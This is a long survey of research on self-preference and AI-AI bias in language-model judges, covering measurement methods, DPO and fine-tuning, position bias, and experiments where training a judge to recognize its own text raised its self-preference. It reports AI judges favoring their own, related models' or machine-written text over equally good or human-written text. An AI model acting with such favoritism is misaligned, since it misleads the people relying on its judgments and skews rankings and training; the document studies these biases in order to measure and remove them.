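# Training methods to reduce self-preference and AI-AI favoritism in language models

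## What self-preference and AI-AI bias are, and how models are trained

A language-model judge is a language model used to score texts or choose the better of two. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own output more than the output's quality warrants. AI-AI bias is a model's tendency to favor text or offers presented by any language model over those presented by humans, more than human judges do. Researchers have measured both tendencies, disagreed about their causes, and tried to remove them through training.

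Most judges are ordinary chat models with a judging prompt. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) distinguish three judging formats in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. In direct assessment, it sees one answer and gives it a numerical score. In rubric-based evaluation, it gets a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as "no commas", and decides whether the answer meets each one.

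Language models are now widely used as judges because they cost much less than human annotators. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paid about $78 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human annotators would have charged $5,000 to $7,500. Leaderboards use judges to rank competing models, and developers use them to choose which of two answers a new model should learn from. An employer who asks a chatbot which of two applicants to interview is also using a model as a judge.

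A biased judge produces a wrong ranking on a leaderboard, but the damage can spread further in training, because models learn from the judge's verdicts. If a judge prefers its own phrasing and a developer trains a new model on its choices, the new model learns that phrasing whether or not it is good. The risk is greatest in self-rewarding training, where one model writes the answers, judges them, and learns from its own verdicts.

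Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how much harm the loop itself adds. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on safety questions, and flipped some of its correct verdicts at random until only 72.1% agreed with those of GPT-5. In one run the judge changed along with the model, as it normally would. In a control run, which shared the same first update, they froze the judge. By the third round, answer quality had fallen by a further 12.8 points with the changing judge and 0.1 points with the frozen one. When initial agreement was only 17.0%, the further losses were 48.8 and 6.0 points. Because the flips were random, these figures show the effect of bad verdicts in general, not of self-preference specifically. But *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports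 that self-rewarding loops amplify self-preference as well.

### Four tendencies that are easy to confuse

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) gives an example of a judge that favors its own text. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some. GPT-4 did too, but only after a disclaimer that, as a language model, it could not see the objects around the user. Human raters preferred the plain list, and so did GPT-3.5. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its own answer with the disclaimer.

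A judge that prefers its own text may be right, because a strong model often writes the better answer. The preference is better evidence of bias when the two answers are equally good or the judge's own is worse. Yang and colleagues give an example of two answers that are about equally good. Asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended tying a bag of vinegar around it, and the two scoring models gave the answers 9.25 and 9.375 out of 10. A judge that keeps choosing its own answer in such pairs is not responding to quality.

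Family preference is the same tendency toward text from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers, and no judge scored its own output. Answers from Google's Gemma models received 54.3% of the available support from the Gemma judge and 45.9% from judges of the other three families. Both figures cover the same answers, so answer quality cannot explain the gap. All four families showed such a gap, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Models can also be related through training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measures how much judges favor "student" models trained on data that a related model generated. The score averaged 23.6% when the judge itself had generated the data, 8.9% when a model from the same series had, and 2.8% when the generator came from the same family but a different series.

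AI-AI bias is a model's tendency to favor text written by any model, related or not, over text written by humans. For example, a shopping assistant might compare two advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and one by GPT-4, and recommend the product in GPT-4's advertisement, though most people shown the pair would choose the other. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested models on similar pairs. They borrowed the design from studies of hiring discrimination in which employers receive identical applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. The model isn't told who wrote which advertisement, so its preference must come from the text.

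A model may also favor a counterpart merely because a label identifies it as an AI. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested this in *LLMs Trust Their Own* by changing the label while keeping the text fixed. They gave twelve models questions with one correct answer, along with replies from seven supposed fellow participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no label, 17.4% when the prompt called them AI assistants, and 11.8% when it called them human. The rates for human-labeled and unlabeled participants were statistically indistinguishable.

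These distinctions matter for removing the bias. Deleting identity labels from a prompt would end the effect that Soffer and colleagues measured, but it would not address the case of GPT-4 and its disclaimer. A judge trained to stop favoring its own text might still favor text from related models, or any text that reads as if a machine wrote it.

### Three proposed causes

One proposed explanation for self-preference is self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from text written by others. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, suggest that models prefer their own outputs because they recognize them. They found that self-recognition and self-preference increase together under fine-tuning. Their use of "self" does not imply self-awareness. They also note that a model could prefer its own text without recognizing it.

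That possibility leads to the second proposal, familiarity. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The same calculation can run over a finished text, and it then shows how predictable the model found each token. Perplexity summarizes the result. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ written in reply to a prompt $x$, it is

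$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right).$$

Low perplexity means predictable text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The log-probabilities that Awuni and colleagues recorded correspond to a perplexity of about 2 for answers from the judge's own family and about 4 for answers from other families.

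Wataoka and colleagues argue that this drives self-preference. They sorted comparisons by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, and found that most judges favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For most of the judges, this preference was about as strong whether or not they had written the predictable answer. On this account, a judge favors text that is familiar to it, and its own text is the most familiar. The researchers could not run this analysis on GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of the eight models tested, because OpenAI did not make its perplexities available. Familiarity may not explain all of the bias. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61% but did not disappear. They do not claim that predictability causes 61% of the effect, since a text can be both easier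 to predict and better.

The remaining proposal is that models may have learned how groups behave, and that an identity label triggers this behavior. The label doesn't have to mention AI. When Soffer and colleagues sorted participants into a meaningless Group Blue and Group Green, models followed a wrong majority 16.4% of the time when it came from their own group and 4.2% of the time when it came from the other.

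Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, doubts that the group label is the main cause of favoritism. Chen put agents into two arbitrarily named groups and had them share out ten points. When agents could not keep points for themselves, the label alone led them to give their own group more than the other, by a median of about six points among the twelve models that showed the effect. When they could keep points, the gap fell to about two. In that version, agents that had watched their group favor its own members did the same, and agents that had watched it favor the other group also favored the other group. Chen concludes that agents conform to the group behavior they have observed. Some of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, split their points evenly in ordinary play, though Astra responded strongly to a scripted history of polarized play.

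Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each assembled sets of story ingredients from a common pool of 200 ready-made sentences, which kept their own writing styles out of the material, and then judged the sets. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the sets and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good sets from bad. When the sets were labeled, those marked "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those marked "another language model", regardless of which model had made them.

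Familiarity cannot explain why a judge treats the same material differently under two labels. The unlabeled result is weaker evidence against familiarity than Chae and colleagues suggest, because no judge had written any of the sentences, which largely removed the usual reason for a text to have low perplexity for a judge. The bias probably has more than one cause, and each calls for a different remedy. To counter familiarity, one would want training examples in which the familiar text is worse, and to counter the effect of labels, examples in which the labels change but the correct verdict does not.

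### How fine-tuning changes a judge

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses examples of correct answers. For a judge, one example is a prompt containing two texts, plus the correct verdict, say "2". Given the prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gives "2" a probability of 0.3, the training program computes a loss of $-\log 0.3 \approx 1.20$. The loss would be zero if that probability were 1. The program then calculates how a small change to each of the model's internal numbers, its weights, would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and goes on to the next example.

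Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers instead. Before DPO, developers who wanted to train on preferences usually fitted a separate reward model to people's choices and then applied reinforcement learning. In that step, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores each one, and the language model becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can pursue the same objective without the separate reward model.

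1. Take a model, usually one that has already gone through SFT, and keep a frozen copy of it as a reference.
2. For each prompt, collect two answers and record which one is preferred.
3. Compare the probability that the model now gives each answer with the probability that the frozen copy gives it.
4. Adjust the weights so that the preferred answer gains ground relative to the rejected one.

To write down the loss that training minimizes, first let $g(y)$ measure how much ground an answer $y$ has gained since training began:

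$$g(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the frozen copy. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. When $\beta$ is larger, a smaller change from the reference is enough to make the loss small.

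In most uses of DPO, the answers are whole replies to a user, but to train a judge, they can be verdicts. *FairJudge* (2026) describes a judge trained this way, first with SFT and then with DPO on pairs of chosen and rejected judgments.

Suppose a prompt shows two summaries of an article. The judge wrote summary 1, another model wrote summary 2, and the gold judges, whose verdicts stand in for true quality, prefer summary 2. Then $y_w$ is "2" and $y_l$ is "1". Say the untrained judge gives "1" a probability of 0.7 and "2" a probability of 0.3, and let $\beta = 0.5$. At the start the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = -\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. After some training the judge gives "2" a probability of 0.6 and "1" a probability of 0.4. Now

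$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.3} \approx 0.693, \qquad \log\frac{0.4}{0.7} \approx -0.560,$$

and the difference, 1.253, times $\beta$ is about 0.626. Since $\sigma(0.626) \approx 0.652$, the loss has fallen to $-\log 0.652 \approx 0.428$, and the judge now picks the better summary.

But the loss measures how far the judge has moved from the reference, not whether its verdict is correct. Suppose a more biased judge starts with a probability of 0.95 for "1" and 0.05 for "2". The same shift in the odds gives the same loss of 0.428, but leaves this judge at about 0.84 for "1", so it still picks its own summary. A falling loss curve therefore does not show that self-preference has gone, which can only be established by testing the verdicts.

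The example also shows how bias gets into training. If a self-preferring judge had supplied the label, "1" would have been the winner and "2" the loser, and the same arithmetic would have made the model favor its own text even more.

Updating every weight in a large model takes a lot of compute and memory, so researchers often train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead. They freeze the original weights, train pairs of small matrices, and add the product of each pair to the frozen weights. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning all work with LoRA adapters.

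### Position bias and order swapping

Many judges also have position bias, which means they favor whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of content. This bias can be mistaken for self-preference or hide it. Awuni and colleagues showed judges every pair in both orders and found that swapping the order reversed 55.4% of verdicts overall and 78.8% of the Gemma judge's verdicts.

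Random indecision cannot easily produce disagreement rates this high. If a judge has a stable preference and expresses it with probability $p$ each time, independently, two verdicts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 50%. A higher rate suggests that the order of presentation affects the verdicts.

The standard remedy is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the texts. Wataoka and colleagues take the judge's probabilities for the verdicts "A" and "B", rescale them to sum to 1, and average each text's score over the two orders. If a judge gives its own text 0.9 when it appears first and 0.4 when it appears second, the text's score is 0.65. Awuni and colleagues instead count the comparison as a tie if the judge prefers a different text after the swap.

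Either way, a pure habit of choosing the first text cancels out, but some real preference may disappear with it. Laurito and colleagues illustrate this with a model that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and in the other 20% of cases picks the machine-written text 90% of the time. Over both orders, it picks the machine-written text 58% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9$), which looks like a mild preference even though the rate is 90% when the model responds to content.

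The order of the summaries in the training data matters for a similar reason. If the judge's own summary came first in every example like the one above, the correct verdict would always be "2", and the model could lower its loss by learning to answer "2" without reading either summary. Including each pair in both orders prevents this.

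## Measurement studies of how much bias there is to remove

The raw self-win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer over another model's. A rate above 50% isn't necessarily bias, because a strong model often does write the better answer. Training such a model until its rate falls to 50% would make it reject some answers that deserve to win.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a judge undervalued its own answers even though its raw rate of picking them suggested mild self-preference. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared its own answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and picked its own 52.3% of the time. Three uninvolved models, acting as gold judges, picked the Qwen answers 54.5% of the time. Training the Qwen judge toward 50% would have increased this 2.2-point error.

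### Comparison with gold judges

Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the gold judges' win rate from the judge's own. They assume that a judge scores each answer by its true quality, plus a bias $b$ that applies only to the judge's own text. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the judge's answer is truly better than the other one (negative if it is worse). With $\sigma$ as the logistic function from the DPO loss, the judge picks its own answer with probability $\sigma(\delta + b)$, and an unbiased judge would pick it with probability $\sigma(\delta)$. The DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is the average gap over all prompts $x$:

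$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big].$$

For a small bias that is only weakly correlated with the quality gap, this is roughly $\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma'(\delta)]\cdot\mathbb{E}_x[b]$, so the score rises in proportion to the bias. But the slope $\sigma'(\delta)$ is largest when the two answers are equally good and shrinks as the quality gap grows. If $b = 0.5$ and the answers are equally good, the judge picks its own 62.2% of the time instead of 50%, a DBG score of 12.2 points. If its answer is much better, say $\delta = 3$, the same bias raises the rate only from 95.3% to 97.1%, a score of 1.8 points. Comparing the scores of models that faced opponents of different strength is therefore risky. The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored only 0.6 points, but the gold judges already preferred its answers 92.4% of the time, which left little room for a higher score.

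The method also depends on the gold judges, here GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Chen and colleagues checked them against people on 100 pairs of answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. People preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time and the gold judges 66%, but the two agreed on only 74% of the individual pairs. For estimating a win rate this is good enough, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In training they don't cancel so neatly, since every verdict becomes a label, and about a quarter of these labels would contradict a human. (People disagree with one another too: Yang and colleagues cite human agreement of 81% to 82% on a similar benchmark.)

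Small models had by far the highest DBG scores. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) scored 41.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Chen and colleagues infer that larger models are fairer judges. But a very small model almost always writes the worse answer and may be unable to tell. If the gold judges preferred its answers in 8% of cases and the model judged at random, it would pick its own answers in 50% of cases and score 42 points without any self-preference.

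### Self-preference or poor judgment

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this problem. They begin with unwarranted self-preference, the cases in which a judge picks its own output and the gold standard picks the other. Let $a$ be the share of comparisons that the judge's answer deserves to win, $W$ the average probability that the judge gives its own answer in those comparisons, and $U$ the average probability that it gives its own answer in the rest. Then

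$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,U - a\,(1-W).$$

The first term is credit the judge wrongly gives itself, and the second is credit it wrongly withholds from itself. The two can cancel, so a judge with $a = 0.6$, $U = 0.3$ and $W = 0.8$ has a net bias of zero even though it makes both kinds of mistake.

Roytburg and colleagues focus on $U$. For each comparison that the judge's answer deserved to lose, they replace that answer with one from another model that also deserved to lose, and ask the same judge again. Write $o_J$ for the judge's answer, $o_K$ for the substitute, $o_R$ for the answer that beat both, and $s(o, o_R)$ for the probability that the judge votes for $o$ over $o_R$. What they call the evaluator-quality baseline is the average of $s(o_K, o_R)$, and self-preference is whatever exceeds it:

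$$T = \mathbb{E}\big[s(o_J, o_R) - s(o_K, o_R)\big].$$

If a judge can't tell a correct proof from a faulty one, it gives each of the two faulty proofs a probability of about 0.5, so the difference between the probabilities is about zero.

They applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. Poor judgment accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. The tiny Qwen model behaved almost as if it were tossing a coin. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests that Chen and colleagues had also used, it gave its own losing answers an average probability of 49.8%, which was 0.2 points below the baseline.

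On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, measured self-preference fell by an average of 98.76%. This average counts a model whose surplus turned negative as a fall of more than 100%, which offsets models that kept much of their bias. Llama-3.2-3B's surplus fell from 30.6% to −5.1%, while Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 54.1% to 20.0%, measured on only 20 problems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, seven of eleven models kept a statistically significant surplus, the largest being 23.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B. Across the eleven models, the surplus averaged about 2 points on MATH500 and 7 on MMLU. Roytburg and colleagues suspect that the judges respond to a persuasive style acquired in post-training.

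With the control applied, the evidence for self-preference was weakest on the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used to link self-preference with self-recognition. In all four reruns, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as judges on two datasets, the surplus was between −17.8 and −22.8 points, meaning that the judges gave their own inferior summaries less support than they gave other models' inferior summaries.

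A substitute that loses to the same opponent may still differ in quality from the judge's own answer. When Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge, the results held up. If the substitute comes from a model related to the judge, the judge may favor it too, and the subtraction will then understate the bias.

A developer who collects every case of unwarranted self-preference to train against may end up with a collection of hard questions. The judge may well get better at those questions, which would lower its self-win rate without changing how it treats its own text compared with someone else's equally bad text. Only a test that substitutes such text for the judge's own could show whether its self-preference had changed.

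### Equal-quality pairs and negative scores

Yang and colleagues compare answers that are about equally good. They had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval prompts. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same prompt count as equal if their average scores differ by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answer against the equally good answers of others, once in each order. For each model, let $\rho$ be the share of these pairs in which it picked its own answer both times.

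Even a fair judge would fall short of 50% on this measure, because some of its verdicts flip when the order does. So Yang and colleagues also had each judge compare pairs of equally good answers by other models, with one answer designated in advance as the target. With $\rho_{\text{null}}$ as the share in which the judge picked the target both times, the bias is

$$\beta = \rho - \rho_{\text{null}}.$$

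Each outside pair enters the baseline twice, with each answer serving once as the target, so $\rho_{\text{null}}$ is exactly half the rate at which the judge picks the same answer after the two are swapped. Subtracting it therefore corrects for inconsistency. Yang and colleagues intend the subtraction to cancel general style preferences as well, but it can't fully do so. A judge that prefers long answers from anyone, and writes long answers itself, will still score above zero.

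Eight of the 20 models had positive scores, nine had negative scores, and three had scores indistinguishable from zero. The table lists seven of the models. Its last column shows how often each judge picked the better of two answers whose scores were at least 2.5 points apart.

| Judge | Picked own answer in both orders ($\rho$) | Baseline ($\rho_{\text{null}}$) | Bias ($\beta$) | Correct on clear-cut pairs |
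|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 | 87% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 0.476 | 0.352 | +0.124 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 | 82% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 0.314 | 0.357 | −0.043 | 85% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 0.236 | 0.388 | −0.152 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% |

Seven of the 20 judges got fewer than 80% of the clear-cut pairs right, and some of these did little better than chance, so their bias scores mean little. But low accuracy does not explain the negative scores, because four of the other 13 judges leaned against their own answers by more than 0.08. Six of the 13 leaned toward their own answers by more than 0.08.

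The weak point is how the study judges two answers to be equal in quality. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point margin for calling answers equal, so some of the "equal" pairs surely weren't equal. Three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, from cases that Yang and colleagues had picked for being difficult, and their groupings matched the equal-or-unequal classification in 79.8% of pairs. The main conclusions also held at margins from 0 to 0.75. These checks make the spread hard to dismiss, even if individual scores are rough.

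Because some judges overvalue their own work and others undervalue it, a method that only lowers self-preference will make some of them more biased. Such methods include training a judge on examples in which the other model's answer always wins, or deducting a fixed amount from the judge's score for its own text. If a treatment lowered every $\beta$ by 0.1, eight of the 20 judges would move closer to zero and 12 would move further away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would end up at −0.329, a larger bias than LongCat-Flash-Chat had before treatment. A developer therefore has to measure the particular judge first, and if it undervalues its own work, the training set needs examples in which its own answer is the correct choice. An average over models would hide these biases, since the 20 scores average about +0.017.

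### Machine-written text against human-written text

These studies compare models with other models, but a judge that is fair to every model could still favor all of them over people. Laurito and colleagues examined this possibility in a 2025 *PNAS* paper. They collected 109 product descriptions from a shopping site, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia, and had five models write a competing text for each: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. The same five models then saw each pair in both orders and chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review, or which film to buy.

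The researchers tried to give the human and model versions the same content. For products, GPT-4 reduced the human advertisement to a list of features, and the models wrote new advertisements from the list. For papers, the models received the full text without the abstract, along with a word limit, because otherwise they wrote two to three times as much as the human authors. For films, the models received only the title and year, so their summaries depended on what they had learned about the plot in training and could differ from the human summaries in content as well as style.

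People may also like machine-written text for good reasons, so Laurito and colleagues hired 13 research assistants, six for each kind of text, to make the same choices without knowing who wrote each text. The last column of the table gives the AI-AI bias.

| Machine-written text | Humans chose it | Models chose it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, by GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Papers, by GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
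| Films, by GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Products, by GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers, by GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films, by GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

The effect is clearest for products, where the human assistants mostly preferred the human-written advertisements and the models mostly preferred the machine-written ones. The differences of 11 to 17 points are much less certain because only six people judged each dataset, and Laurito and colleagues call the human comparison preliminary.

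*Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025), a letter to the journal, raised two objections. The texts were not labeled by author, so the models may have responded to regularities of style rather than to who wrote them. The human texts, especially amateur ones, may also have been less polished, in which case some of the preference would reflect a real difference in quality. Yu also asked whether the remedy should be correcting the models or giving more people access to AI writing help.

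Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues responded to this criticism of their study in *Reply to Yu et al.* (2025). They largely accept the point about style and describe a possible halo effect, in which a model rates a product more highly because its description is written in a familiar machine style. They still count this as an error, because the style of an advertisement is poor evidence about the product. On quality, they reply that professionals often write product descriptions and that scientists work hard on their abstracts. They add that they measured how far the models' preference exceeded human preference in order to allow for texts that communicate better. This answer is good but limited, because it relies on the same small group of assistants.

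If AI-AI bias is the excess over human preference, an unbiased model would choose machine-written text as often as humans do. For texts by GPT-4, that is 36% of the time for products and 61% for papers. Training on balanced verdicts, with human and machine text winning equally often, would therefore teach a model to choose machine-written text too often for products and too rarely for papers.

### A shared taste or a preference for one's own text

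Since the same five models wrote and chose, the data from Laurito and colleagues can answer another question. Did GPT-4 pick GPT-4's advertisements because a language model wrote them, or because GPT-4 did? Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the public data, 21,828 valid choices in all, and arranged them in three tables, one for each kind of text. Each table has a row for every writer $i$ and a column for every chooser $j$. In each cell, $y_{ij}$ is the share of choices in which $j$ preferred $i$'s text to the human one. Żatuchin then fitted an additive model:

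$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall level, $a_i$ measures how attractive writer $i$'s text is to all the models, and $b_j$ measures how much chooser $j$ likes model-written text in general. The bracket equals 1 when writer and chooser are the same model and 0 otherwise, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The own-model premium, $\gamma$, is the extra share of choices that a model gives its own text after accounting for $\mu$, $a_i$ and $b_j$. In a complete table, $\gamma$ equals the average of the five cells in which a model judged its own text, minus the average of the other 20.

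The premium was +0.013 for products, −0.010 for papers and +0.054 for films, and +0.019 when all three were pooled. To test whether chance could produce a pooled premium this large, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as "own" for each writer in all 120 possible ways. The pooled premium was at least as large as the real one in 17 of the 120 ($p = 0.14$). A model chose its own text more often than any other model chose it in only four of the 15 rows, and chance alone would give three.

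Żatuchin estimates that the pooled test behind this null result would have detected a true premium of 0.05 in 97% of cases and one of 0.034 in 80%, so it could easily have missed a smaller premium. The result for films is inconclusive, because the chance of detecting a premium of 0.05 for films alone was only 42%. An ordinary regression on the individual choices gives a highly significant premium, but Żatuchin rejects it because the cells vary about four times as much as expected from random sampling. GPT-3.5 was particularly inconsistent. Its preference for GPT-4's summaries was 0.54, 0.66 and 0.70 in three runs of the same film comparison.

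Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares that the question studied in the re-analysis bears on this business. This is less of a concern because anyone can recompute the figures from the public counts. The age of the models is a more serious limitation, since none of the five came out after 2024 and Żatuchin limits the finding to them. The premium is also an average over the five models, so a positive premium in one could offset a negative one in another, much as the scores of Yang and colleagues nearly cancel.

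All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models' rates were therefore 41 to 59 points above the human rate, but their additional preference for their own text was only about 2 points. In this setting, the models mostly favored model-written text in general rather than their own.

A developer has to treat the shared taste and the own-model premium as different targets. Reducing the shared taste requires training pairs that set human text against machine text, with verdicts that reflect human choices, while reducing an own-model premium requires pairs that set the judge's own text against another model's. A judge trained only on pairs of model-written answers could become neutral among models and still choose GPT-4's advertisement over a human's nine times out of ten. Switching to a different model as judge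 counters an own-model premium, but not a taste that the replacement shares.

The own-model premium can be large in other datasets. Tan and colleagues gave four models questions, each with two background passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. Żatuchin ran the same test on their results and found a premium of +0.148. But a passage that a model wrote to answer a question also contains claims the model would already make, so a preference for it may reflect agreement with the content. The four models also came from two families, and on average they favored passages by another model in their family almost as much as their own.

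### Families, rubrics and revisions

Awuni and colleagues estimate that judges favor their own model family by 6.7 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. They compare different judges on the same answers, as they did for Gemma, and find that Qwen and Yi each favor their own family by 7.6 points. Comparing the support a judge gives its own family with the support it gives others would instead put Qwen at 16.0 points and Yi, a weaker family, at −0.4, because that comparison mostly measures which family writes better answers. The average effect is large enough to matter on a leaderboard, since eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the AlpacaEval 2.0 top ten they examined were smaller than 6.7 points.

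Pombal and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own answers even when the criteria are objective, using rubrics that a program can check. They measured how often a judge wrongly marked a failed criterion as met, and divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, a test of simple instructions, 11 of 12 judges had ratios above 1, but few of the differences were statistically significant. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 reached a ratio of about 20, but 97% of its verdicts were right, and when errors are this rare, a handful of them can produce a huge ratio. On HealthBench, which grades medical conversations on more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 favored its own answers there, with a ratio of 1.54, while Llama 4 Maverick, with a ratio of 0.71,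 was stricter with its own answers than with those of other models.

Self-preference may be absent when models revise text. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had four mid-tier models write drafts that broke an instruction, then offered a correction that a program had confirmed. The model that wrote the draft and a model from another family each decided whether to accept the correction. Over 85 drafts, the drafting models rejected 15.3% of the corrections and the outside models rejected 20.4%. The gap of −5.1 points has a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7, and Guey and Bougault caution that they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. Their comparison also doesn't separate the effect of authorship from differences in how strict the models are. Rejection rates were similar for all four drafting models, between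 13.7% and 17.5%, but ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% for the outside models, so the gap depends heavily on which outside model is used.

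## Experiments showing that training creates or strengthens self-preference

Measuring finished models shows how biased they are but not why. To investigate the cause, experimenters can train a judge further and compare its verdicts on the same texts before and after. The quality of the texts cannot explain any change in the verdicts.

### Teaching a judge to recognize its own text

Panickssery and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind in 2024. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarize news articles from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each training example showed a model an article and two summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person. SFT taught the model to answer "1" or "2" when asked which summary it had written. After training the model on 500 articles, they showed it pairs of summaries from 500 other articles and asked separately which summary it had written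 and which it preferred.

The table gives the average probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to its own summary, over both orders, so 0.5 is neutral.

| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Its own summary (XSUM) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Its own summary (CNN) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
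| The longer summary (CNN) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The summary with more vowels (CNN) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| The more readable summary (XSUM) | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Training GPT-3.5 to identify who wrote a summary made it prefer its own summaries far more often, even on the collection it had not trained on, although no training example involved judging which summary was better. The quality of its summaries did not justify this increase. Panickssery and colleagues hired human raters, who chose GPT-3.5's summaries 43% of the time against GPT-4's and 58% against Llama 2's.

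The researchers acknowledge that this link alone does not prove that recognition causes preference. Training may simply have taught GPT-3.5 one way of choosing, which it then applied to either question, since the two prompts are nearly identical and both require "1" or "2" as the answer. The controls in the last three rows of the table also fit this explanation. When GPT-3.5 learned to pick the longer summary, both of its scores on CNN fell below 0.2, presumably because its own summaries there were usually the shorter ones. In every fine-tuned row, the recognition and preference scores are within 0.03 of each other.

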